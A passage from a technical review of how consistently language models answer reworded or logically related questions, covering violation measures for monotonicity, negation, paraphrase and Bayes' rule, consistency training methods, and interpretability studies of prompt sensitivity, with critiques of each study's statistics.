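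$$\bar{c}(x) > \bar{c}(x')$$

For example, if a model answers "Dublin" in 12 of 16 replies to a question about the author of *Dracula*, but in only 9 of 16 replies to the same question about Bram Stoker, its confidence is 0.75 on the harder question and 0.56 on the easier one.

Matta and colleagues' main model, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, broke the rule on 31.0% of the questions. When they used the model's confidence ratings for its own answers, violations fell to as little as 4.9%. They don't regard this as an improvement, because the model rated nearly all its answers close to 100% and their test accepts equal values. Freedman and Toni's monotonicity test counts equal values as failures, so the same overconfidence would have failed almost every pair there.

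Matta and colleagues also tested other models on a smaller sample. The question counts in the table are calculated from the standard errors they report.

| Model | Violations | Standard error | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40.0% | 8.3 points | 35 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 7.2 points | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.7% | 6.9 points | 38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.5% | 6.6 points | 40 |
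| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 14.3% | 9.4 points | 14 |

The nominal sample was 200 questions per task, so most questions evidently dropped out. LLaMA-3.2-3B looks best only because it had two violations in 14 questions. The differences in the table are all too small to rank the models.

Chance alone could also produce many of these violations. If a model's true confidence is 0.75 on both questions, sampling 16 replies to each will put the harder one ahead about 42% of the time. If its true confidence is 0.85 on the easier question and 0.75 on the harder one, the order will still come out wrong in about one pair in six. Matta and colleagues counter that inconsistencies grew when they used more replies per question, which noise wouldn't explain. But the difference between paraphrases grew, not the violations of this rule.

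There is a logical gap as well. Matta and colleagues say that answering the full question correctly always entails answering the easier one correctly. Imagine a model that is torn between Bram Stoker and Oscar Wilde as the author of *Dracula*, with a probability of 0.5 each. It is certain that Wilde was born in Dublin and 60% sure that Stoker was. Its confidence that the author was born in Dublin should then be

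$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

while its confidence about Stoker is only 0.6. That breaks the rule, yet the model's beliefs are perfectly coherent, because the right final answer can come from the wrong author. The appendix describes the easier question differently, as the first step alone ("Who wrote *Dracula*?"), but the example breaks that version too, at 0.8 against 0.5. Such cases should be rare when the answer is a person's name and fairly common when it is a country or a language that several candidates share.

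Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the share of matching replies doesn't measure them well. The temperature makes the second explanation more likely. At 0.5, sampling squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and rescales them, which favours a leading answer most when its rivals are weak. Suppose each answer is a single token. If "Dublin" and "Cork" each have a probability of 0.50 on the easier question, both stay at 0.50. If "Dublin" has 0.45 on the harder question and 55 other towns have 0.01 each, "Dublin" rises to 0.97, which reverses the correct order of the original probabilities.

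A fairer version of the test would sample at temperature 1, ask each question many more times and count only differences too large to be noise. It would also leave out pairs in which a wrong first step can lead to the right final answer. The true violation rate could well be far below 31%, but estimating it would require these changes.

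## Other logical rules, and whether one kind of consistency brings another

A program that answers "70%" to every question about the future never changes its answer after a rewording, and never gives an event a lower probability than another event it must be at least as likely as. But it also gives 70% to both "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?", when the two probabilities should add up to 100%. An evaluator with time for only a few checks needs to know whether real models that pass one kind of consistency check usually pass the others.

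### Negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule

Besides testing monotonicity, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 three checks on probability forecasts. Each has a violation score between 0 and 1.

The negation check asks for the probability that an event $A$ will happen and, separately, for the probability that it won't ($A^c$). For example, one question asks whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the other asks whether half or less will be. The two answers should add up to 1:

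$$v_{\text{neg}} = \left|P(A) - \big(1 - P(A^c)\big)\right|$$

The paraphrase check puts the same question in four wordings, an original and three paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked. The violation is the largest gap between any two answers:

$$v_{\text{para}} = \max_{i,j}\left|P(A_i) - P(A_j)\right|$$

The check on Bayes' rule involves two events. The model estimates the probability of $A$, of $B$, of $A$ if $B$ happens, and of $B$ if $A$ happens. There are two ways to get from these to the probability that both events happen, and they must give the same result:

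$$v_{\text{Bayes}} = \sqrt{\left|P(A \mid B)\,P(B) - P(B \mid A)\,P(A)\right|}$$

As with monotonicity, a violation above 0.2 counts as strong. These are the results at temperature 0:

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong | GPT-3.5-turbo, mean | GPT-4, strong | GPT-4, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 0.34 | 10.9% | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 0.21 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
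| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 0.28 | 58.8% | 0.25 |

GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor on negation and paraphrase, but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, with 30 strong violations against 35. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks could keep exposing failures even if models improve drastically. They may be right, but the three rows are hard to compare because the last formula includes a square root.

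### The price of an inconsistency

Daniel Paleka, who also worked on the 2023 study, and other colleagues (2024) proposed a common unit for such failures. They measure an inconsistency by the guaranteed profit it offers someone who bets against the forecaster.

Suppose the forecaster has to buy or sell tickets at its own probabilities, and each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. If it gives both $A$ and $A^c$ a probability of 60%, a bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.20 and pay out only $1, because exactly one of the two events will happen. The bettor's sure gain of 20 cents equals the negation violation of 0.20. If the forecaster gives two paraphrases different probabilities, the bettor can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, and the gain again equals the violation.

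Bayes' rule takes an extra step. Suppose the forecaster gives $P(A) = 0.4$ and sets $P(B)$, $P(B \mid A)$ and $P(A \mid B)$ all to 0.5. The bettor buys a ticket on "$B$, if $A$ happens" for 50 cents, refunded if $A$ doesn't happen, and half a ticket on $A$ for 20 cents. If both events happen, the two pay $1.50, a profit of 80 cents. Otherwise the bettor loses 20 cents, so the two purchases are equivalent to buying a ticket on "$A$ and $B$" for 20 cents. The bettor can also sell the corresponding tickets with $A$ and $B$ swapped, which is equivalent to selling a ticket on "$A$ and $B$" for 25 cents and makes the sure gain 5 cents.

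Fluri and colleagues would score this set $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.22, and call it a strong violation. A negation pair that let the bettor gain 5 cents would score 0.05. A violation counts as strong if the bettor gains more than 20 cents on negation or more than 4 cents on Bayes' rule.

This difference could explain most of the gap in GPT-4's results. If all the correct probabilities were 50% and each of the model's estimates had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 9 points, the model would have strong violations on about 12% of the negation pairs and 66% of the Bayes sets. GPT-4's actual figures are 10.9% and 58.8%, so it may have been about equally imprecise on both checks, with no special weakness in conditional probability.

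To test whether sampling alone could explain the errors, Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrase check but asked the exact same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. They ran this control only for paraphrases, and sampling noise probably matters more for Bayes' rule, where much smaller errors count as violations.

Even for a single kind of consistency, results can depend heavily on which part of the input the evaluator rewords. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to predict from a list of case facts whether a court would find a human rights violation. When they paraphrased one fact at random, the prediction rarely changed, and only if it had been close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact the classifier attended to most, it changed half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of the others.

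### Symmetry and transitivity

BECEL, a benchmark that Myeongjun Jang and colleagues published in 2022, adds two more rules, which apply to relations between sentences. Symmetry means that the order of the two sentences doesn't matter. If $f(a,b)$ is the model's answer to whether $a$ and $b$ mean the same, then

$$f(a,b) = f(b,a)$$

The rule doesn't apply to implication, which may hold in only one direction.

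Transitivity links three sentences. If $a$ implies $b$ and $b$ implies $c$, then $a$ implies $c$:

$$f(a,b) = \text{yes} \;\text{ and }\; f(b,c) = \text{yes} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(a,c) = \text{yes}$$

A program can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a program might label two sentences as equivalent if they share at least half of their words. This program is symmetric, because the order of the sentences doesn't affect how many words they share. But $a$ can share half of its words with $b$, and $b$ its other half with $c$, while $a$ and $c$ have none in common, so the program violates transitivity. It also fails when someone inserts "not", because one word hardly changes the overlap.

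### Prompting for one kind of consistency

In theory, some kinds of consistency do bring others. Suppose a model's probability for $A^c$ adds up to 1 with its probability for $A$ in one wording, and also with its probability for $A$ in another. The two wordings must then get the same probability. More generally, if the violations are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the two answers can't differ by more than their sum:

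$$\left|P(A_1) - P(A_2)\right| \leq v_1 + v_2$$

This works only if the test pairs every wording with the same negated question. In practice, a negation test pairs only one wording of each question with its opposite, so a model can pass it and still be sensitive to paraphrase.

Fluri and colleagues tested whether improving one kind of consistency also improves the others. In one prompt, they told the models to write down the opposite question first and then answer both together. In another, they told the models to rewrite the question in a standard form and answer that version. The table shows the share of strong violations.

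| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

The negation prompt cut GPT-4's strong violations on the negation check from 19 pairs to 5. GPT-4's other results changed little. Its paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 questions, which could be chance. But GPT-3.5-turbo's also rose, from 32 to 43, so the prompt certainly didn't improve paraphrase consistency and may have made it worse.

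A likely reason is that a model given both questions in the same prompt can estimate one probability and subtract it from 100% to get the other. The two answers then add up, but the estimate can still change just as easily when the questions are reworded.

The paraphrase prompt didn't work even for paraphrases. The models didn't always arrive at the same standard form, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the instructions also confused them. GPT-3.5-turbo violated Bayes' rule in fewer sets under both prompts (26 and 23, down from 35), although neither prompt mentions conditional probabilities. GPT-4 showed no such improvement.

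### Are larger models more consistent?

If all kinds of consistency improved as models grew, they wouldn't need separate work. The evidence is mixed even for rewordings. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks with ten paraphrased instructions each and had GPT-4 judge whether pairs of replies matched. The larger models gave more consistent replies. Vicuna scored 80% at 13B and 65% at 7B, while Llama 2 scored 72% at 13B and 57% at 7B.

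Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites a contrary finding by Bowen Cao and colleagues for the chat version of Llama 2. Its accuracy varied slightly more between prompts at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, with standard deviations of 15.6 and 13.3 points respectively. The 70B model's accuracy differed by 45 points between its best and worst prompts.

These findings are compatible because agreement between answers and variation in accuracy are different measures. A more accurate model tends to give more consistent answers across prompts, while a weak model's accuracy can vary little between prompts because it is low on all of them.

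Sadrieh's own experiments show both patterns. He fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models (about one billion parameters or less) and large ones (eight billion), then measured how much the score on each item varied across wordings, counting only items that a model solved in at least one wording. The lowest variance among the small models was about 0.06, while the best large models stayed below 0.03. The average gap between the best and worst wording was 29 points for the small Llama and 22 for the large one, but for Qwen the gap was wider in the large model. The training method differed along with size, since he trained all the weights of the small models but only small added matrices (a method called LoRA) in the large ones.

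High accuracy by itself keeps this variance low, as it does with PSS, the sensitivity score from ProSA, so a large model may look steadier just because it is right more often. That steadiness is still useful to a user, but it isn't evidence that the model has become less affected by the wording of questions it finds hard.

Chess engines allow a cleaner comparison, since more search makes the same engine stronger. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero eight times as much search per position, its inconsistencies fell on every check, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check.

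### Instruction tuning

Developers usually train a base model further on examples of instructions and good replies. These datasets contain many phrasings of similar requests, so the training might unintentionally teach a model to ignore phrasing. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset.

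They measured the spread of MMLU accuracy over three instructions, and how well a model's answers agreed on PARAREL, which words each fact in several ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". They also trained each model on the tasks in the paraphrase and negation parts of BECEL, then tested it on those parts. On the negation part, a model should change its answer, much as it should after a contrast edit.

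| Measure | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions | Versions that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU spread (lower is better) | 1.6 points | 0.2 to 1.1 | 10 |
| PARAREL agreement | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% | 8 |
| BECEL, paraphrase | 84.7% | 84.8% to 89.4% | 10 |
| BECEL, negation | 42.3% | 42.8% to 51.9% | 10 |

Accuracy on MMLU rose too, from 31.1% to between 33.6% and 45.3%. One kind of training appears to have improved several kinds of consistency at once, but some of the gains are tiny. On PARAREL, only six exceed the 1.4-point margin that Fierro and colleagues set for a real difference. They also had to prompt the base model differently from the tuned ones, which may explain part of the gap between them.

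Different versions gained most on paraphrases and on negation. Across the ten versions, the correlation between the two BECEL scores is only 0.25, and it falls to −0.17 without the version tuned on the FLAN dataset, which did well on both. The version tuned on worked-out reasoning had the best negation score but gained nothing on PARAREL. Instruction tuning therefore seems to help with both kinds of consistency largely independently, though ten models are too few to be certain.

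### Training on paraphrases

Zhao and colleagues trained Vicuna and Llama 2 directly for consistency, in two stages. They first trained the models on tasks with paraphrased instructions, pairing every paraphrase of a task's instruction with the same reference answer. Each tuned model then answered the paraphrased instructions and graded its own replies: 0 for the wrong type of answer, 1 for a wrong answer of the right type, and 2 for a correct answer. In the second stage, they trained the model to prefer replies graded 2.

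The next table shows agreement between replies on 56 new tasks, followed by ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a reply's wording matches the reference.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary tuning | Paraphrased instructions | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.37 | 0.78 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.41 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.83 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.42 |
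| Llama 2-7B | 0.57 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.28 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.72 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.33 | 0.81 / 0.35 |

Ordinary tuning produced most of the gain in agreement for Llama 2-7B, while the two special steps produced about two thirds of it for Vicuna-7B. Quality also rose, which makes sense because the model has the reference answer when it grades a reply, so it learns to answer correctly under every wording, and agreement follows. Despite the method's name, its reward never compares two replies.

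*Flip-Flop Consistency* describes a training method that needs no reference answers. If more than half of a model's answers to several wordings of an item match, the method trains the model to give that answer to every wording. An extra term shifts the model's predictions for wordings where it was unsure or disagreed towards its predictions for those where it confidently gave the majority answer. On eleven datasets, the method raised average agreement by 11.6 points for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and 14.2 points for a Llama model of the same size, and raised F1 by 8.9 and 8.0 points respectively.

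The averages hide some important exceptions:

| Model and dataset | Agreement before and after | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| Qwen, StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| Qwen, WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama, WiC | 59.5 → 65.1 | 35.4 → 29.8 |

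On WiC, both models became more consistent but less accurate. The majority answer is least reliable on datasets where the model was already weak, and there the training teaches the model to repeat its mistakes. If three of five wordings produce the same wrong answer, the method trains the model to give that answer to the other two as well, even if it had answered both correctly.

### Does the training carry over?

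Training on paraphrases of one task can also help with paraphrases of another. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, when the Qwen model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, by an average of 7.5 points. This result doesn't show whether such training also helps with negation.

Sadrieh got less encouraging results on the same eleven datasets. He trained models on 48 other datasets with several methods, including PPCL, which adds a penalty whenever the model's probabilities differ between two wordings of an item. PPCL gave the best results for the larger Llama model. For both Qwen models, however, it led to more variation across wordings than any other method and lower accuracy than ordinary training with one wording per task. Sadrieh concludes that the penalty enforces consistency only on the kinds of task the model trained on.

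Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. *Flip-Flop Consistency* used log-likelihood scoring, whereas Sadrieh had the models generate text and compared it with the reference. When he also tried log-likelihood scoring, most methods became nearly indistinguishable for the larger Qwen. His training and test tasks also differed more, since none of the training datasets covered the kinds of task in the test.

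Mixing many wordings into ordinary training gave the highest accuracy for three of Sadrieh's four models, but it didn't reduce the variation on single items. He traces this to conflicts during training. For 57% of the weights in the smaller Llama, at least two wordings of the same examples pushed the weight in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the adjustment. His methods pick the dominant direction for each weight and ignore wordings that disagree. This roughly halved the variation in the two small models. The smaller Llama lost some accuracy but the smaller Qwen didn't, and the advantage disappeared in the larger models.

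None of these three studies tested negation, contrast edits, Bayes' rule or any other logical rule after training. It is therefore still unknown whether a model that learns to ignore wording also becomes more logical, and the prompting experiment is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Monotonicity inside the network

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, changed the network itself. They trained T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, to summarise news. Its layers alternate between attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each word's representation. They forced the relevant weights in the feed-forward blocks to be zero or positive, so raising one of a block's internal coordinates can never lower another.

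Summaries got only slightly worse, with ROUGE-L falling from 25.0 to 24.2 out of 100. To test robustness, the researchers used HotFlip, an attack that replaces up to five tokens with the ones expected to do the most damage. It succeeded on 63% of 100 articles against an ordinary model with the same training and on 19% against the monotone one. (The 69% in the paper's abstract is for a model without that training.)

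Monotonicity here is a property of numbers inside the network, not of the model's forecasts. Attention remains unrestricted, so the model as a whole isn't monotone, and its forecasts for later years could be out of order. Cooper and colleagues didn't test the order of forecasts or the effect of rewordings.

The robustness result itself is also in some doubt. HotFlip chooses its replacements using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each token would affect the error. Cooper and colleagues attribute their result partly to the monotone blocks weakening these gradients. But weak gradients may only make the replacements that would fool the model harder to find. Testing the monotone model on the replacements found for the ordinary one would help settle this. They made such a comparison possible for another attack, which puts a fixed phrase before every article, but that attack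 barely worked on any of the models.

### When the score becomes the target

A high consistency score is evidence that a model follows meaning because a model that follows meaning would get one and most others wouldn't. Training on the score makes it easier for the others to get one too. Suppose that 90% of models that follow meaning pass a test, that 30% of the rest pass it as well, and that a given model has an even chance of being either. If it passes, the probability that it follows meaning rises to

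$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%$$

Now suppose developers train every model to pass, so that the rates become 95% and 90%. The same calculation gives 51%, and the test has told us almost nothing. (These numbers are made up.)

The WiC results show how this can happen, since agreement rose while correctness fell. Sadrieh's measure leaves out items that a model gets wrong in every wording, so that uniform failure doesn't count as stability. But the score can still improve when training makes a model worse. An item that the model gets right in half of the wordings counts heavily against it, but the item drops out if training makes the model get it wrong in all of them. Sadrieh shows one item for which his method had this effect.

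Zhao and colleagues' reward is safer because it depends on correct answers, so a model can't earn it by repeating a mistake. But it requires known answers, and Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for questions whose answers nobody knows.

When a model is trained for consistency, the best protection is to keep some checks out of training. A developer who trains a model to agree across paraphrases could test it on contrast edits, which change the question so that the old answer is wrong. If the training only taught the model to stick to its answers, it will do worse on these edits than it did before training.

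## What inconsistent answers show about a model's internal logic

Researchers often move from changed answers to claims about how a model reasons. Kostić and colleagues, for example, inferred from lost accuracy that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammar. Fluri and colleagues describe their forecasting questions as a test of whether a model's forecasts reflect a "logically consistent internal world model". The reasoning behind such claims is roughly this:

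1. A system with a settled view on a question gives the same answer every time someone asks it that question.
2. These prompts ask the same question.
3. The model's answers to them differ.
4. Therefore, the model has no settled view on that question.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. A faulty paraphrase makes premise 2 false, and a misread reply makes premise 3 false. The controls described earlier deal with both problems, so only premise 1 still needs to be examined.

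Premise 1 depends on what "settled view" means. If it means only a habit of giving the same answer, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is then just that the answers differed. If it means a state inside the model that produces the answers, the conclusion is informative, but the premise may be false because other things also affect what the model writes, just as a tired doctor can misstate a drug's maximum dose despite knowing it.

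The conclusion also applies to only one question at a time. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 2% of the GSM8K questions after two judges had checked the rewordings, so the argument could show at most that the model had no settled view on those questions.

### Close calls

A small shift in probability is enough to flip an answer when the two leading options have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but not when they have 0.95 and 0.05.

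The size of such a push is easiest to compare in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which for two options is the difference between their raw scores. The table shows the effect of a rewording that lowers the preferred answer's log-odds by 0.1 or 1. The last column assumes rewordings push the log-odds up or down at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Original probability | Log-odds | After a push of 0.1 | After a push of 1 | Share of rewordings that flip the answer |
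|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.485 | 0.277 | 48% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.679 | 0.462 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.2% |

The wording has the same effect on the log-odds in every row, yet the answer in the first row flips almost half the time and the answer in the last row almost never does. Counting changed answers therefore partly measures how evenly the model was split between answers before the rewording. It can also miss large effects, such as a fall in an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, which shifts the log-odds by about 4.2 but leaves the answer unchanged.

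Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a settled view, but will still say "heads" one day and "tails" the next if forced to choose. A model can likewise have stable confidence without a stable answer. Sampling noise also changes answers even when the probabilities stay the same. Premise 1 is more plausible as the claim that a settled view produces similar *probabilities* in every wording.

Near-indifference doesn't explain every changed answer, however. Zhuo and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's average confidence was 0.78 on items it got right about half the time. If a model gives B a probability of 0.95 in one wording and C a probability of 0.95 in another, no single degree of confidence fits both. The argument is most convincing in such cases, and evaluators can look for them whenever they have access to the probabilities.

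*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how strongly a language model believes something from its next-token probabilities alone. This assumes that those probabilities measure confidence. But as with POSIX, a new template can change a token's probability without changing which option the model favours.

### Knowing a fact without using it

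Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says. By analogy, a language model may hold the information it needs but fail to use it under some wordings.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested this with comparisons such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They proceeded as follows:

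1. They chose ten attributes, including river length, building height and stadium capacity, and collected up to 1,000 well-known examples for each from Wikidata.
2. They asked a model for each value in three wordings and kept the number in which the model was most confident.
3. They asked the model to compare pairs, using six wordings and both orders of the two names. Three of the wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller.
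4. They checked each choice against the true order and against the order implied by the model's own numbers.

For all ten models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, ranking pairs by the numbers the model gave was more accurate than asking it to compare them directly. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparison, but their numbers gave the right order more often. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better numbers than some much larger models but did worse on the comparisons, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their mistakes.

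Lehmann and colleagues then looked for shortcuts. A model might prefer the name in a certain position, the more famous name, or the name that tends to appear near words such as "longest". These cues often point to the right answer, since famous mountains tend to be high. The researchers therefore selected a balanced set of comparisons in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. For each cue, they calculated

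$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue points to the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue points to the wrong answer})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. The ratio for name order was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, so it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the model's preferred position. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for nearby words. The ratio for the models' own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models.

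A simple statistical model that used only these three cues predicted the smallest language models' choices better than their own numerical estimates did. For larger models, the estimates were the better predictor. Larger models also tended to follow their estimates when the two values were far apart and the estimates were accurate, which is when relying on them is safest. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at using their knowledge selectively.

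They also report that either the numbers or the cues explain the vast majority of choices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each comparison has only two possible answers, so any choice matches one of the two when they disagree. If the numbers and cues agree on 60% of pairs, a coin toss matches at least one of them 70% of the time.

It is also uncertain whether a model has one stored number for each item. In one case, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier when asked for the heights directly. When asked which was lower, it used heights of 1,482 and 1,547 metres in its written reasoning and chose Mount Davis. That choice was correct and agreed with the second pair of numbers, but contradicted the first. The method also slightly overstates the models' knowledge, because when a reply contained several numbers, the script took the one closest to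 the truth.

If the competence defence is right, changing the conditions should help a model use its knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answered. Accuracy on the comparisons rose by 5 to 9 points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by nearly as much. But agreement still fell short of the nearly 100% expected if the models had recalled both numbers and compared them. In many of the replies the researchers read, the model seemed to pick an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

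If every mistake counts as a failure of performance, however, no result could ever show that a model lacks the knowledge. Anyone who uses this defence should therefore name the conditions under which the model will succeed, so that others can check. And a model that can state the heights of two mountains but doesn't use them when comparing the mountains has some knowledge but reasons poorly with it.

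### Unstable interactions behind stable answers

Lehmann and colleagues studied only what models write. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how a model combines the words of a question, and whether the way it combines them changes with the prompt template even when the answer doesn't.

An interaction is the effect that several words have together, beyond what they contribute separately or in smaller groups. In "He is a green hand", for example, the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To measure such effects, the researchers hide some of the words behind a mask token and record $v$, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is

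$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

The made-up scores below show how an interaction can change while the output stays the same.

| Words the model can see | Score, template 1 | Score, template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "green" only | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "hand" only | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The score is 1.5 under both templates when both words are visible. The interaction falls by three quarters because the model responds differently to the incomplete sentences.

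Qin and colleagues apply this to whole questions in five steps:

1. They treat the words of the question and its options as variables and leave the template unmasked.
2. They run the model with every possible combination of words hidden. A question with 13 such words needs $2^{13}$, or 8,192, runs.
3. They calculate the interaction for every group of words, rescale the results so that the largest has size 1, and keep those above 0.1.
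4. They repeat this with a template that differs only in details such as capital letters and separators.
5. They compare each interaction $I$ under the first template with its value $I'$ under the second:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

This value is 0 if nothing changes, 0.67 if the interaction doubles and 2 if it switches between supporting and opposing the correct answer. The model's interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) is the average of this value over all kept interactions, template pairs and questions.

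In one of the paper's examples, the model must say which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the template was changed to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In the paper's case studies, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign or changed by more than a factor of two even when the model gave the same answer.

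They calculated IPS for 50 open models on ARC and MMLU. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B, and models with lower values tended to give more consistent answers. Instruction-tuned models were almost always less sensitive than the base models they came from, and larger models less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example helped most. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than ordinary ones. Most of the improvement came from interactions between small numbers of words, while interactions between many words stayed unstable. The same patterns held on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions.

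These IPS values are very high. If the interactions under the two templates were unrelated, with random sizes and signs, the average IPS would be about 1.4 to 1.5 for several common distributions. When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions changed sign, as would also happen by chance.

Models may process a question almost from scratch under each template, or the measure may magnify small differences. Computing an interaction between $k$ words involves adding and subtracting $2^k$ scores. If each score shifts a little and independently between templates, the shift in the interaction is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2^k}$, which is about 3 for three words and 32 for ten. This alone would make interactions between many words the least stable, as Qin and colleagues found. Their extraction method favours a small number of strong interactions, which may limit this magnification.

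Qin and colleagues also rely on a theorem that the interactions add up exactly to the model's score for every masked version of the question. This is true of any function, even a lookup table, so it doesn't show that the model combines words this way. Better evidence is that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely.

Even if the instability is real, the model may still have a settled answer. A person can work out 17 × 6 as 10 × 6 plus 7 × 6 one day and as 20 × 6 minus 3 × 6 the next, and be sure of 102 both times. But the results do suggest that getting the same answer each time is poor evidence that the model used the same process.

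### The distance between two wordings

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause of changed answers in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They treat the rest of the model as a mathematical function of the hidden state $h$. If two prompts with the same meaning produce states $h_0$ and $h_1$ at some layer, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much the log-probability of the correct answer $y$ will differ:

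$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log P$ shows how steeply the output changes in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated difference can't be larger than steepness times distance:

$$\left|\nabla \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)\right| \leq \|\nabla \log P(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

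Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using the twelve templates from ProSA. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The steepness fell, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier whose middle layers move pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models are so sensitive to wording because the models move prompts with the same meaning apart.

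However, the output may change little even when the limit is high. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the gradient is (0.1, 0) and the hidden states for the two prompts differ by (0, 70). The limit is 7, but the estimated change is 0 because the hidden states differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. Real prompts can differ in such directions too. For example, a model may need to represent whether a question was formal or casual, even though the correct answer is the same.

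The distances also can't be compared directly with those in the image classifier, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to length 1, so no distance between them could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is only possible without this scaling. Hidden states usually get longer in deeper layers of a language model, so the distance between them can grow even if the angle between them stays the same. Showing that models drive the hidden states of same-meaning prompts apart would also require a comparison with prompts that differ in meaning. The approximation is only reliable for small distances, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors.

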